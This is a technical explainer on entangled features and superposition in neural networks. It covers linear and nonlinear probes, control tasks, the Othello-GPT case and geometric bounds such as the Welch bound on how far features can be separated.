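# Entangled information in neural networks: telling a property of the model from a limit of the method

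## What it means for information to be entangled

A neural network stores many pieces of information in the same internal numbers, and researchers call two pieces entangled when attempts to separate them fail. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a city's country from its language inside the language model Llama2-7B, but the two stayed hard to separate under all five of their supervised methods. Because the methods had different training objectives, this shared difficulty could mean that the model keeps the two attributes together, but it could also come from a weakness that all five methods share.

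### Activation vectors, features and decoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector, and in a language model it computes one for each position in the text. The length of the vector is the width, m, which is 4,096 in Llama2-7B. Its entries are commonly called neurons.

A feature is a property of the input that the investigator thinks the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or an image contains a dog. Training produces no list of features, so each one starts out as a hypothesis. The concept itself is also unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of "feature" and held only loosely to the one they preferred.

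The usual account of how features enter the activation vector is additive. Each of d features has a direction, a fixed vector of length m, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here f₁ is the value of the first feature and w₁ is its direction. Word vectors are a familiar example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In this account, activations depend linearly on the features, but the features can be complicated functions of the input. The claim that real networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has considerable experimental support but hasn't been established for every feature or every network.

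A decoder is any procedure that estimates feature values from an activation vector. The simplest is the linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. Investigators fit it to predict one feature that they have named and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of candidate directions. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the entries, and investigators work out afterwards what each entry responds to. The SAE that Huang and colleagues trained on Llama2-7B had 16,384 entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

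A common score for a decoder on one feature is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons seem like a natural place to look for features, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated properties. A neuron can be polysemantic even if the network has not mixed those properties together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows why with an example of two neurons.

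Let the first neuron hold f₁ and the second hold f₂. The feature directions are then the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now rotate the whole code by 45 degrees. The directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the activation vector becomes

h = (0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂, 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂)

Each neuron now responds to both features, so someone recording from one neuron at a time would call each of them polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back restores the original code exactly: f₁ is 0.71 times the sum of the two neurons, and f₂ is 0.71 times their difference (second minus first). The mixed responses come from the choice of axes, so the features are not entangled.

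The choice of axes sometimes matters. It doesn't if the next step in the network is a plain matrix multiplication, because one can rotate the activations and apply the opposite rotation to the weights that follow without changing what the network computes. But many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. After a ReLU, the rotated code is (0, 0.71) both for the input f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1 and for f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.5, so it no longer distinguishes the two. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. A privileged basis somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons, though they found that features often don't.

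In superposition, by contrast, no rotation can separate the features. A space of width m has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than m features as directions, some of those directions must overlap. A readout along one of them then also picks up part of any other active feature it overlaps with, an error called interference.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's, meaning that their inner product is not zero, and a single decoder must recover all the features to a stated accuracy. The rotated code fails the overlap condition, however polysemantic its neurons look. Overlapping directions from which no decoder could recover the values would fail the recovery condition, so the term applies only when the features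 are still recoverable to the stated accuracy.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a network spreads its representations over many neurons is decades old. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work by Geoffrey Hinton from 1981, which suggested that representations need not line up with single neurons. Experimenters later found polysemantic neurons in both brains and artificial networks. Meanwhile, researchers in disentangled representation learning tried to train networks in which each direction captures one underlying factor of the data, such as the colour or position of an object. They mostly assumed that there were fewer factors than dimensions. A later theorem showed that such disentanglement is impossible without labels or further assumptions.

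The superposition hypothesis drops that assumption. Elhage and colleagues, who gave the hypothesis its current form in 2022, wrote that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea", and pointed to distributed codes in neuroscience and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements. They added a network whose true features were known. They generated artificial features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A linear map W compressed the features x into a narrow layer, and they trained the network to reconstruct x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

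With five features, a width of two and every feature active all the time, the network stored the two most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. Without the ReLU, the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions. Overlapping works because sparse features are rarely active together, so they rarely interfere, and when they do, the ReLU with a negative bias b cuts off small amounts of interference. The paper describes it as very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

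Interference between features that occur together can add to the signal, so the 2022 account, which treats interference as noise, has needed amending. Its treatment is reasonable for features that vary independently. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of small network on the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in Wikipedia passages. The network arranged the words' directions to reflect which words occur together, so that "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". Because this interference adds to the signal, a linear decoder can succeed despite the overlap. The effect was strongest when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights.

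### Four meanings of "entangled"

Researchers use "entangled" to make at least four claims: that information is lost, that one class of decoder fails where another succeeds, that an intervention cannot change one feature without changing others, and that the data do not determine what the features are.

Information about a feature is lost when inputs that differ in that feature give the same activations. For example, suppose two features are each 0 or 1, and a layer of width one computes h = f₁ − f₂. Then h is 0 whether both features are on or both are off, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Showing that information is lost requires finding a pair of inputs like this. Even many failed decoders are weaker evidence, because another one might succeed.

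Exact collisions are fragile, however. If the code is changed to h = f₁ − 0.9f₂, the four combinations give 0, 1, −0.9 and 0.1, which are all different. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activation vectors at the last token is a very smooth function of the network's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of landing in. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters that separates the prompts. It then shows that gradient descent does not move the parameters into that set, and it reports no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.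 The guarantee does not extend to quantised networks, whose numbers are rounded, or to networks with non-smooth activation functions, and one can build a collision by hand by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding.

For a property that the prompt determines, such as which city it names, strict loss is therefore an unlikely explanation in a language model. But the theorem guarantees only that two vectors differ, with no minimum difference, and telling 0.1 from 0 takes a more precise decoder than telling 1 from 0. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the exact prompt with an algorithm that uses the activation vectors at every position and runs the model on one candidate token after another until the vectors match, which is a search that a layer of the network does not perform on its input.

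Entanglement is decoder-dependent when one class of decoder cannot separate two features but another can, so the information is present but not readable by every decoder. For the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂, Shi and colleagues suppose that each feature is on with a small probability p, independently of the other. A decoder that takes the positive part of h for f₁ and the negative part for f₂ errs only when both are on, and its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 when p is 5%. The best linear decoder estimates f₁ as p + h/2. When only f₂ is on, this estimate falls to p − 0.5 although the true value is 0, and the R² stays at one half however rare the features become. To establish this kind of entanglement, an investigator needs to show both the linear decoder's failure and another decoder's success on the same activations, because a linear decoder would also fail if the feature were absent.

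*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from neuroscience. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder can't recover it until the brain has processed the signal further. The same point applies to sparse autoencoders. The encoder of a standard one is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so its failure to separate two features is a failure of one class of decoder.

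Two features are causally entangled when changing one inside the network also changes the behaviour tied to the other, even if decoders can read them separately. Huang and colleagues test for this with an interchange intervention, in which they run the model on a prompt about Paris, replace part of an activation vector with the value that part takes on a prompt about Tokyo, and look at the output. If the replaced part carries only the continent, the model should now put Paris in Asia and still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If it outputs "Japanese", the intervention has changed both attributes. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a harder case, where the intervention should change the country of Paris to Japan but leave its language as French. A successful probe cannot replace this kind of test because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an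 internal state can hold relevant information in an easily decodable format and still play no part in behaviour.

In the remaining sense, the features themselves are non-identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions are compatible with more than one set of features, beyond trivial differences of order and scale. An investigator might have the activations of the two rotated neurons but no labels. If f₁ and f₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve, a plot of the activations is a round cloud, and any pair of perpendicular axes describes it equally well. If each feature is usually zero, the points gather along two lines that show the axes. Evidence of non-identifiability is either a proof or another set of features that satisfies the same assumptions and fits the same activations equally well. Shi and colleagues separate this question from decoding, since a decoder may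 recover feature values accurately while the directions behind them remain undetermined.

### What has to be stated first

Once the feature and the inputs are specified, whether information is lost depends only on the network, because the definition covers every possible decoder. The other three claims are incomplete without further choices. "These two features are entangled" is true or false only once the speaker specifies a type of decoder and a threshold, such as linear decoders and an R² of 0.9. A causal claim needs the layer and position of the intervention, the outputs that count as a change, and the separating map. This map is the function that turns activations into supposedly separate features, such as a rotation or an SAE encoder. A claim about identifiability needs its assumptions stated, since in the round cloud example, assuming sparse features instead of normally distributed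 ones reverses the answer. The claims are still objective, because the network and the data determine the answer once these choices are made.

The country and language result is a causal claim based on fairly narrow experimental choices. All five methods intervened on the activation vector at the last token of the city's name, and all five assumed that the feature would be a subset of the neurons or a flat subspace. Huang and colleagues note that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers, and they warn that other models could behave differently. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, reports evidence of separation in Gemma-2 and, more weakly, in Llama-3.1. Lost information is an unlikely cause of any entanglement in these models, because the vector at the end of "Paris" almost certainly still determines which city was in the prompt. A separate question, which investigators usually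 check first, is whether a simple decoder can read the country and the language from that vector.

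## What probes can and cannot show

An investigator trains a probe to check whether a decoder can read a city's country from an activation vector. The investigator runs the network on many prompts, records the vector at one layer and position each time, and pairs it with the correct country. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's, and the score is the probe's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each country and picks the country with the largest. The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear function such as the ReLU between two layers of weighted sums.

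What a probe's accuracy measures depends on how the test examples differ from the training examples. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes this problem for decoders of brain activity. A decoder trained to tell cats from dogs in a set of photographs will succeed again on the same photographs, even if it reads only the retina, because different images cause different responses there. Showing that a brain region separates cats from dogs requires testing the decoder on new animals. Similarly, a probe for a city's country needs to be tested on cities that were absent from its training data. Otherwise, it may only have memorised that Paris goes with France.

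The weights of a successful probe are also hard to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas show that a linear decoder can give a large weight to a measurement with no information about the feature, because subtracting that measurement cancels noise in another one.

### Information and usable information

Researchers have often preferred simple probes, on the reasoning that a complex probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. They took the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a label T, such as a word's part of speech, and the activation vector R:

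I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the entropy of the label, the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(T | R) is unknown, but any probe's average log loss is an upper bound on it, because the loss equals H(T | R) plus an error term that is never negative. H(T) minus the log loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so by this reasoning an investigator should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

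The same framework leads to an awkward result. By the data-processing inequality, no function c of the vector can carry more information about the label than the vector does:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A network's activations are a function of the input sentence, so they can't contain more information than the sentence does about a label such as part of speech. If different sentences also always give different activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain just as much information about the label. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for the language model BERT, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for decoder-only transformers. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about language rather than the network.

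Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes can miss information that a perfect probe would find. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. In English, uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. But in Finnish it fell to 0.25 with BERT and to 0.19 with fastText, and BERT did worse in six of the eleven languages. BERT's vectors can't contain less information about the tag than fastText's, because a BERT vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The scores reflect how easily a probe could find the information with limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues also drew this conclusion and called for a precise definition of "ease of extraction".

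A candidate definition had appeared two months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. For an activation vector X and a feature Y, they first define the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f\[X\](Y)]

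The usable information, which they call V-information, is the improvement over the best prediction made without the vector:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the feature. The earlier code h = f₁ − f₂ therefore contains less usable information for a linear decoder than for a decoder that applies a threshold.

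Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. To a reader with unlimited computation, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until someone decrypts the message. Likewise, a later layer of a network can make a feature easier to read without adding information about it.

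Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, uses an even smaller example in a theory of memory. Suppose there are two cells, where one stores x₁ ⊕ x₂ and the other stores x₂, and ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, reading either cell alone gives no information about x₁, but reading both determines it exactly.

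Under this definition, the investigator must choose the family of decoders. Kriegeskorte and Douglas favour linear decoders because a single downstream neuron could perform the same readout. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, set out the case for nonlinear ones: networks are nonlinear and may store features nonlinearly, and a probe built like the network may better reflect what the network can use. They also give an extreme example of how a powerful probe can mislead. Developers sometimes train a language model to caption images from the output of a frozen image encoder. The language model is then formally a probe of the encoder, but much of its success comes from its own abilities.

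### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a determiner. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two accuracies:

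selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were about as accurate as MLPs on part-of-speech tagging, and more selective. MLPs were more accurate on the harder task of predicting which words depend grammatically on which others.

Low selectivity is easy to misread. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task for every word it has already seen. They argue that choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorisation is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The activation vector usually identifies the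 word, so it also contains the information needed to predict the random tags.

Low selectivity therefore shows that the probe could have reached much of its score without the feature, though the feature may still be present. High selectivity is more informative. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves the pattern within each sequence but breaks its link to the activations. On a two-valued parity label, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, and the real probes at least 0.9997.

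Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does equally well on that network, the original network's training didn't produce the result. This control was important in the best-known dispute about linear and nonlinear probes.

### The Othello-GPT case

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. To find out whether it kept track of the board without being shown it, they trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty.

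Linear probes did badly on the model trained on synthetic games, with accuracies between 76% and 79%. Nonlinear probes reached between 88% and 98%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) summarises the nonlinear result as a fall in error from 26.2% on a randomly initialised network to 1.7% on the trained one. The random network is a good control because an MLP probe that could work out the board by itself should have done so there too. The natural conclusion was that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

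In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe, classifying each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. Black discs count as "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves. With these labels, a linear probe was about 99% accurate at the fourth layer. Linear probes for black and white in the same study reached only 62% to 75%, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could read the new labels even from an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

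A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let r be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let s be +1 if Black is moving and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then the product

c = r × s

If the activations hold r and s along separate directions, a linear probe can read each of them but cannot multiply them to get c. When all four combinations are equally common in the data set, the best linear estimate of c from r and s is always zero. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. Wu's two memory cells have the same structure, since c depends on whether r and s agree. A linear colour probe should therefore work if the investigator trains and tests it only on Black's moves, where "black" and "mine" are the same label.

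A later check suggests that the original linear scores showed even less about the model than they seemed to. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well one can predict the board from where players placed their discs, ignoring every flip. This baseline is about 80% accurate for black and white, based on the figures in the paper. The linear probe scored 74.5%, so disc placement alone can account for its score. The nonlinear probe scored 89.2%, which is 45% of the way from the baseline to perfect accuracy. For "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe scored 98.6% and the nonlinear probe 98.5%. The linear score was 92% of the way from the baseline to perfect accuracy.

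The probes in both earlier papers worked correctly. Colour is entangled for linear decoders in this network, but the board position is not, because a linear probe can read the same discs as "mine" and "yours". The investigators found entanglement because they chose colour as the concept to probe for. Lee and colleagues conclude more generally that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and data set. There is no general procedure for finding the right relabelling, so a failed search is weak evidence that no such relabelling exists.

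### Two harder cases

In other cases, the nonlinear probe itself raises doubts. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. Each one is the average activation vector on prompts with worked examples of the task minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf used 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of the 72 pairs of task and model, Nadaf tested whether a decoder could read the correct answer from the activations when no function vector had been added.

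The simplest decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer and has no weights to train. It counted as successful if the correct answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. It succeeded for 61 of the 72 pairs. A tuned lens, which first corrects the scale and offset of each entry, succeeded for one more. A two-layer MLP succeeded for five more, and no decoder succeeded for the remaining five. These counts are slightly inconsistent because Nadaf lists the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Llama model twice, as the tuned-lens success and as one of the five that needed the MLP.

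The clearest nonlinear success was the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. The MLP scored 0.912, while the logit lens and tuned lens both scored 0.081 and a control MLP trained on shuffled labels scored 0.346. On another task, naming the colour of an object, the MLP scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on all six models, but the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99, so without them the study would have reported six false positives. The task has so few possible colours that a probe can score well by listing the ten most common answers and ignoring the input.

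The five failures are less conclusive than they look. Three of them are on the colour task, where the control score is at least 0.88, so a real probe has almost no room to score higher and show that it has read anything. The MLPs also had little training data. The synonym task, for example, had 88 word pairs, about 70 of them for training, and the test words were new. Function vectors steered the models successfully in all five cases, but the model may compute the answer only once the function vector is added, so this doesn't show that the unsteered activations contained it.

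A different difficulty arises with ANI-2x, a neural network that predicts the energies of molecules. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) wanted to know how well the network's activations represent a molecule's geometry (how its atoms are arranged) separately from its composition (which atoms it contains). Steier fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations from the composition, subtracted the prediction, and probed the remainder for the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between the highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals. This gap depends on both geometry and composition.

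A linear probe reached an R² of 0.331 and an MLP reached 0.784. Steier reads the difference of 0.453 as evidence that the geometry is present but nonlinearly entangled with other features. However, the comparison is uneven because the MLP score comes from earlier experiments that removed composition in a slightly different way. Under that method, the linear probe scored 0.276.

A more serious problem is that the MLP score is too high to reflect geometry alone. By Steier's calculation, composition explains 0.389 of the variance in the gap, so geometry can explain at most 0.611. The MLP scored 0.784, so it must have recovered some composition as well. The subtraction removed only what a linear function of composition could predict, and Steier shows that a nonlinear probe can recover the rest. When the target was average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, a linear probe scored about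 zero after the subtraction, while a tree-based nonlinear probe scored 0.93. Steier therefore recommends linear probes for this kind of data.

A cleaner test in the same paper compares molecules with the same chemical formula, so composition cannot help the classifier. A linear classifier on the ANI-2x activations correctly ordered 87.6% of these pairs by HOMO-LUMO gap. Much of the geometry is therefore linearly readable, and the 0.453 figure does not measure how much more of it is entangled.

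### Readable features that the network may not use

Even a perfect linear probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Some features become readable without any training at all. Suppose two features a and b are each 0 or 1, and the activation vector contains both of them along with one neuron that has arbitrary weights:

y = ReLU(a − 0.5b)

This neuron's output y is 1 if only a is on, 0.5 if both a and b are on, and 0 otherwise. So 2a − 2y is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise, which is the logical AND of a and b. A linear probe can therefore read "a and b" perfectly, although nothing in the network was designed or trained to compute it.

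The weights in this example are not special. On two binary inputs, the output of any neuron has the form

y = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₁₂(a AND b)

and the AND is linearly readable as long as c₁₂ is not zero. For a ReLU neuron with random weights, this is generally true if the ReLU cuts off some of the four input combinations but not all of them. With enough random neurons, the same holds for every pair in a fixed list of binary features, though a narrow layer can provide all the ANDs only approximately. A probe for "is a French city" could thus succeed because the network represents "is French" and "is a city", even if no later layer ever uses the combination.

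Probing a network with random weights shows how readable a feature is before training, but testing whether the trained network uses the feature requires an intervention. Nanda and colleagues intervened on Othello-GPT by editing its representation of the state of individual squares, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

### What each combination of results permits

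The strongest result is a linear probe that succeeds on new inputs and does much worse on control labels and on an untrained network. This shows that the feature is linearly readable at that layer and that training has made it more so. When probing for two features, they must also vary independently in the test data. If every city in the test is in a country with its own language, one direction in the activations could serve both the country probe and the language probe. The test needs cities such as Montreal, which is French-speaking but not in France, to distinguish the two features.

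If the linear probe fails and a nonlinear one passes the same controls, the information is present, but the feature as the investigator has defined it is entangled for linear decoders. Before attributing this to how the network organises its information, the investigator should look for another definition of the feature that a linear probe can read, as in Othello-GPT. The investigator must also check that the nonlinear probe isn't reconstructing its answer from some other feature, as with ANI-2x.

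A linear probe sometimes scores higher than a nonlinear one. In *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe at the second layer of one transformer scored 0.560 on a binary label for depth, and an MLP scored 0.525. A large enough MLP can reproduce any linear probe, so a lower score for the MLP suggests a training problem or too little data rather than a property of the activations.

When every probe fails, the information may be absent, the network may compute it at a later layer or another position, or the probes may have been too weak or trained on too few examples. More failed probes make absence more plausible if the same probes succeed on comparable features, but proving absence would require finding two inputs that differ in the feature and produce identical activations.

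## How much separation the geometry allows

Sometimes a probe fails because no probe of its kind could have succeeded. An investigator can often check this by calculation, because the width m, the number of features d and the number k that are active at once limit how accurate a decoder can be.

### Two features in one dimension

For the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂, the R² of a ReLU decoder approaches 1 as the features become rare, while the best linear decoder stays at one half. The linear limit follows from a short calculation. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, so it has variance p(1 − p). Its covariance with h has the same size, and h has twice that variance. The R² of the best linear prediction is the squared correlation:

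R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

The probability p cancels, so rarity doesn't help a linear decoder.

The example also shows the best that any decoder can do. When h is 0, the features are either both on or both off, and a decoder can do no better than predict the probability that both are on. At p = 5%, this best decoder has an R² of 0.9475. The ReLU decoder already reaches 0.9474, so an investigator who measured 0.947 would have no reason to look for a better decoder.

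Sharing a dimension can still produce less error than using it for one feature. Shi and colleagues calculate that the shared code with the ReLU decoder has a total squared error of 2p². Storing only f₁ and always guessing 0 for f₂ has an error of p, which is larger whenever p is below one half. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, pairs of features with opposite directions were the first form of superposition to appear as the features became sparser.

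### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, have pairwise inner products of −1/2. If the features along them are never negative and only f₁ is active, with value 2, reading h along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers all three feature values exactly.

If f₁ and f₂ are both 1, the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU decoder reports both features at half their value. A decoder can still recover the correct values by searching for a non-negative combination of at most two features that produces the observed point. Only one such combination exists, because every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions.

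If all three features are 1, their directions sum to zero, so the activations are the same as when nothing is active, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features never changes h, so the values 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same activations as 1, 0 and 0. Shi and colleagues point out that these directions are spread as far apart as possible, so wide angles alone don't guarantee recovery. Recovery also depends on which features can be active together.

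### Signal, interference and residual

Larger codes have too many combinations to check one by one, but a linear readout has a simple general form. Write the activation vector as h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d + r, where the residual r is whatever the listed features leave out. Reading f₁ with a vector v₁ gives

v₁·h = (v₁·w₁) f₁ + Σ_{j≠1} (v₁·w_j) f_j + v₁·r

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference from other active features, and the last term is the residual's contribution.

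Interference depends on how the readout vector overlaps with the other features' directions, and only indirectly on how the feature directions overlap with each other. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. If each feature's readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, a linear decoder recovers both features perfectly. They also construct codes in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and every feature is still linearly readable. This requires long vectors, and it stops being possible as all the lengths approach 1 and the permitted error approaches 0. A high cosine similarity between two feature directions is therefore weak evidence that the features are entangled.

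### The Welch bound and a worked case

When features outnumber dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives its minimum. Suppose all feature directions have length 1 and each feature's readout vector is its own direction. The inner products then form a d-by-d matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its rank is at most m, and the squared entries of such a matrix must add up to at least d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the d(d − 1) other entries. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than their root mean square, so

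largest overlap ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))]

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same minimum applies to any linear readout scaled so that its signal term equals the feature's value.

For a width of 4,096, as in Llama2-7B, and a hypothetical 65,536 features, the bound is about 0.015. Random directions come close, with a typical overlap of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. But the largest of their two billion pairwise overlaps is roughly 0.1.

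In a random code, the contributions of different active features have random signs and partly cancel. With k other features active at value 1, the typical interference is √(k/m). For m = 4,096, this is 0.05 with 10 active features, 0.11 with 50 and 0.22 with 200. At 1,024 active features it reaches 0.5, half the size of the signal.

Whether an interference of 0.11 matters depends on how the decoder is scored. Suppose the features are binary and the decoder counts a feature as on if its readout exceeds 0.5. An inactive feature crosses this threshold only if the interference is at least 4.5 times its typical size, which happens about three times in a million. But there are more than 65,000 inactive features, so the decoder raises about one false alarm for every five inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the total number of errors, including missed active features, to about one for every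 120 inputs.

The same readouts have a very low R². A result in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that when d features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average R² of any linear readout from m dimensions is at most m/d. This limit is 1/2 for two features in one dimension and 1/16 here. If 50 of 65,536 features are active at a time, each is on for about one input in 1,300. Its variance is so small that slight interference on all the other inputs outweighs it. A low R² for a linear probe of a rare feature therefore doesn't show that the feature is hard to detect.

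### Reading every possible input

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means a linear readout recovers every feature's value to within a tolerance ε. The three directions at 120 degrees show the difference. Because they sum to zero, any linear readout that gives more than 0.5 when f₁ alone is on must give less than −0.5 when f₂ and f₃ are both on, although the correct value of f₁ is then 0. The code represents the features linearly, but no linear readout keeps every error below 0.5 once two features can be active.

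Linear representation without linear accessibility is the setting of compressed sensing. Its classical result is that some codes with a width of order k log(d/k) allow a decoder to recover every input with at most k active features exactly. Of all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed h, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. It solves this optimisation problem anew for each input, so it isn't linear. Random directions give a suitable code with high probability, but if a code maps two different sparse inputs to the same h, no decoder can tell them apart.

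Garg and colleagues bound the width needed for one fixed linear map to read every such input. They show that a width of order k² log d is sufficient for a fixed tolerance, and that order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically in k instead of linearly.

The proof of sufficiency uses random directions in a space wide enough to make every overlap smaller than ε/k, so the total interference from k active features cannot exceed ε. For 65,536 features and a tolerance of one half, this construction needs about 4,400 dimensions if k = 5. If k = 50, it needs about 444,000, which is useless because 65,536 dimensions would be enough to give each feature its own.

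The proof of necessity covers every choice of directions and readouts. The matrix of overlaps between readouts and feature directions has rank at most m. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair whose overlap exceeds ε/k. Garg and colleagues then use a result from graph theory to show that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it. At least k of those interfere with the same sign, so an input that activates them together shifts that feature's readout by more than ε.

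These bounds assume values between −1 and 1, and they require success on every combination of active features, however unlikely. The formula for the necessary width contains an unspecified constant, so it can't give an exact limit for a particular network. The theorem also requires d to be large compared with k³. With 65,536 features and a tolerance of one half, it applies only up to k = 14.

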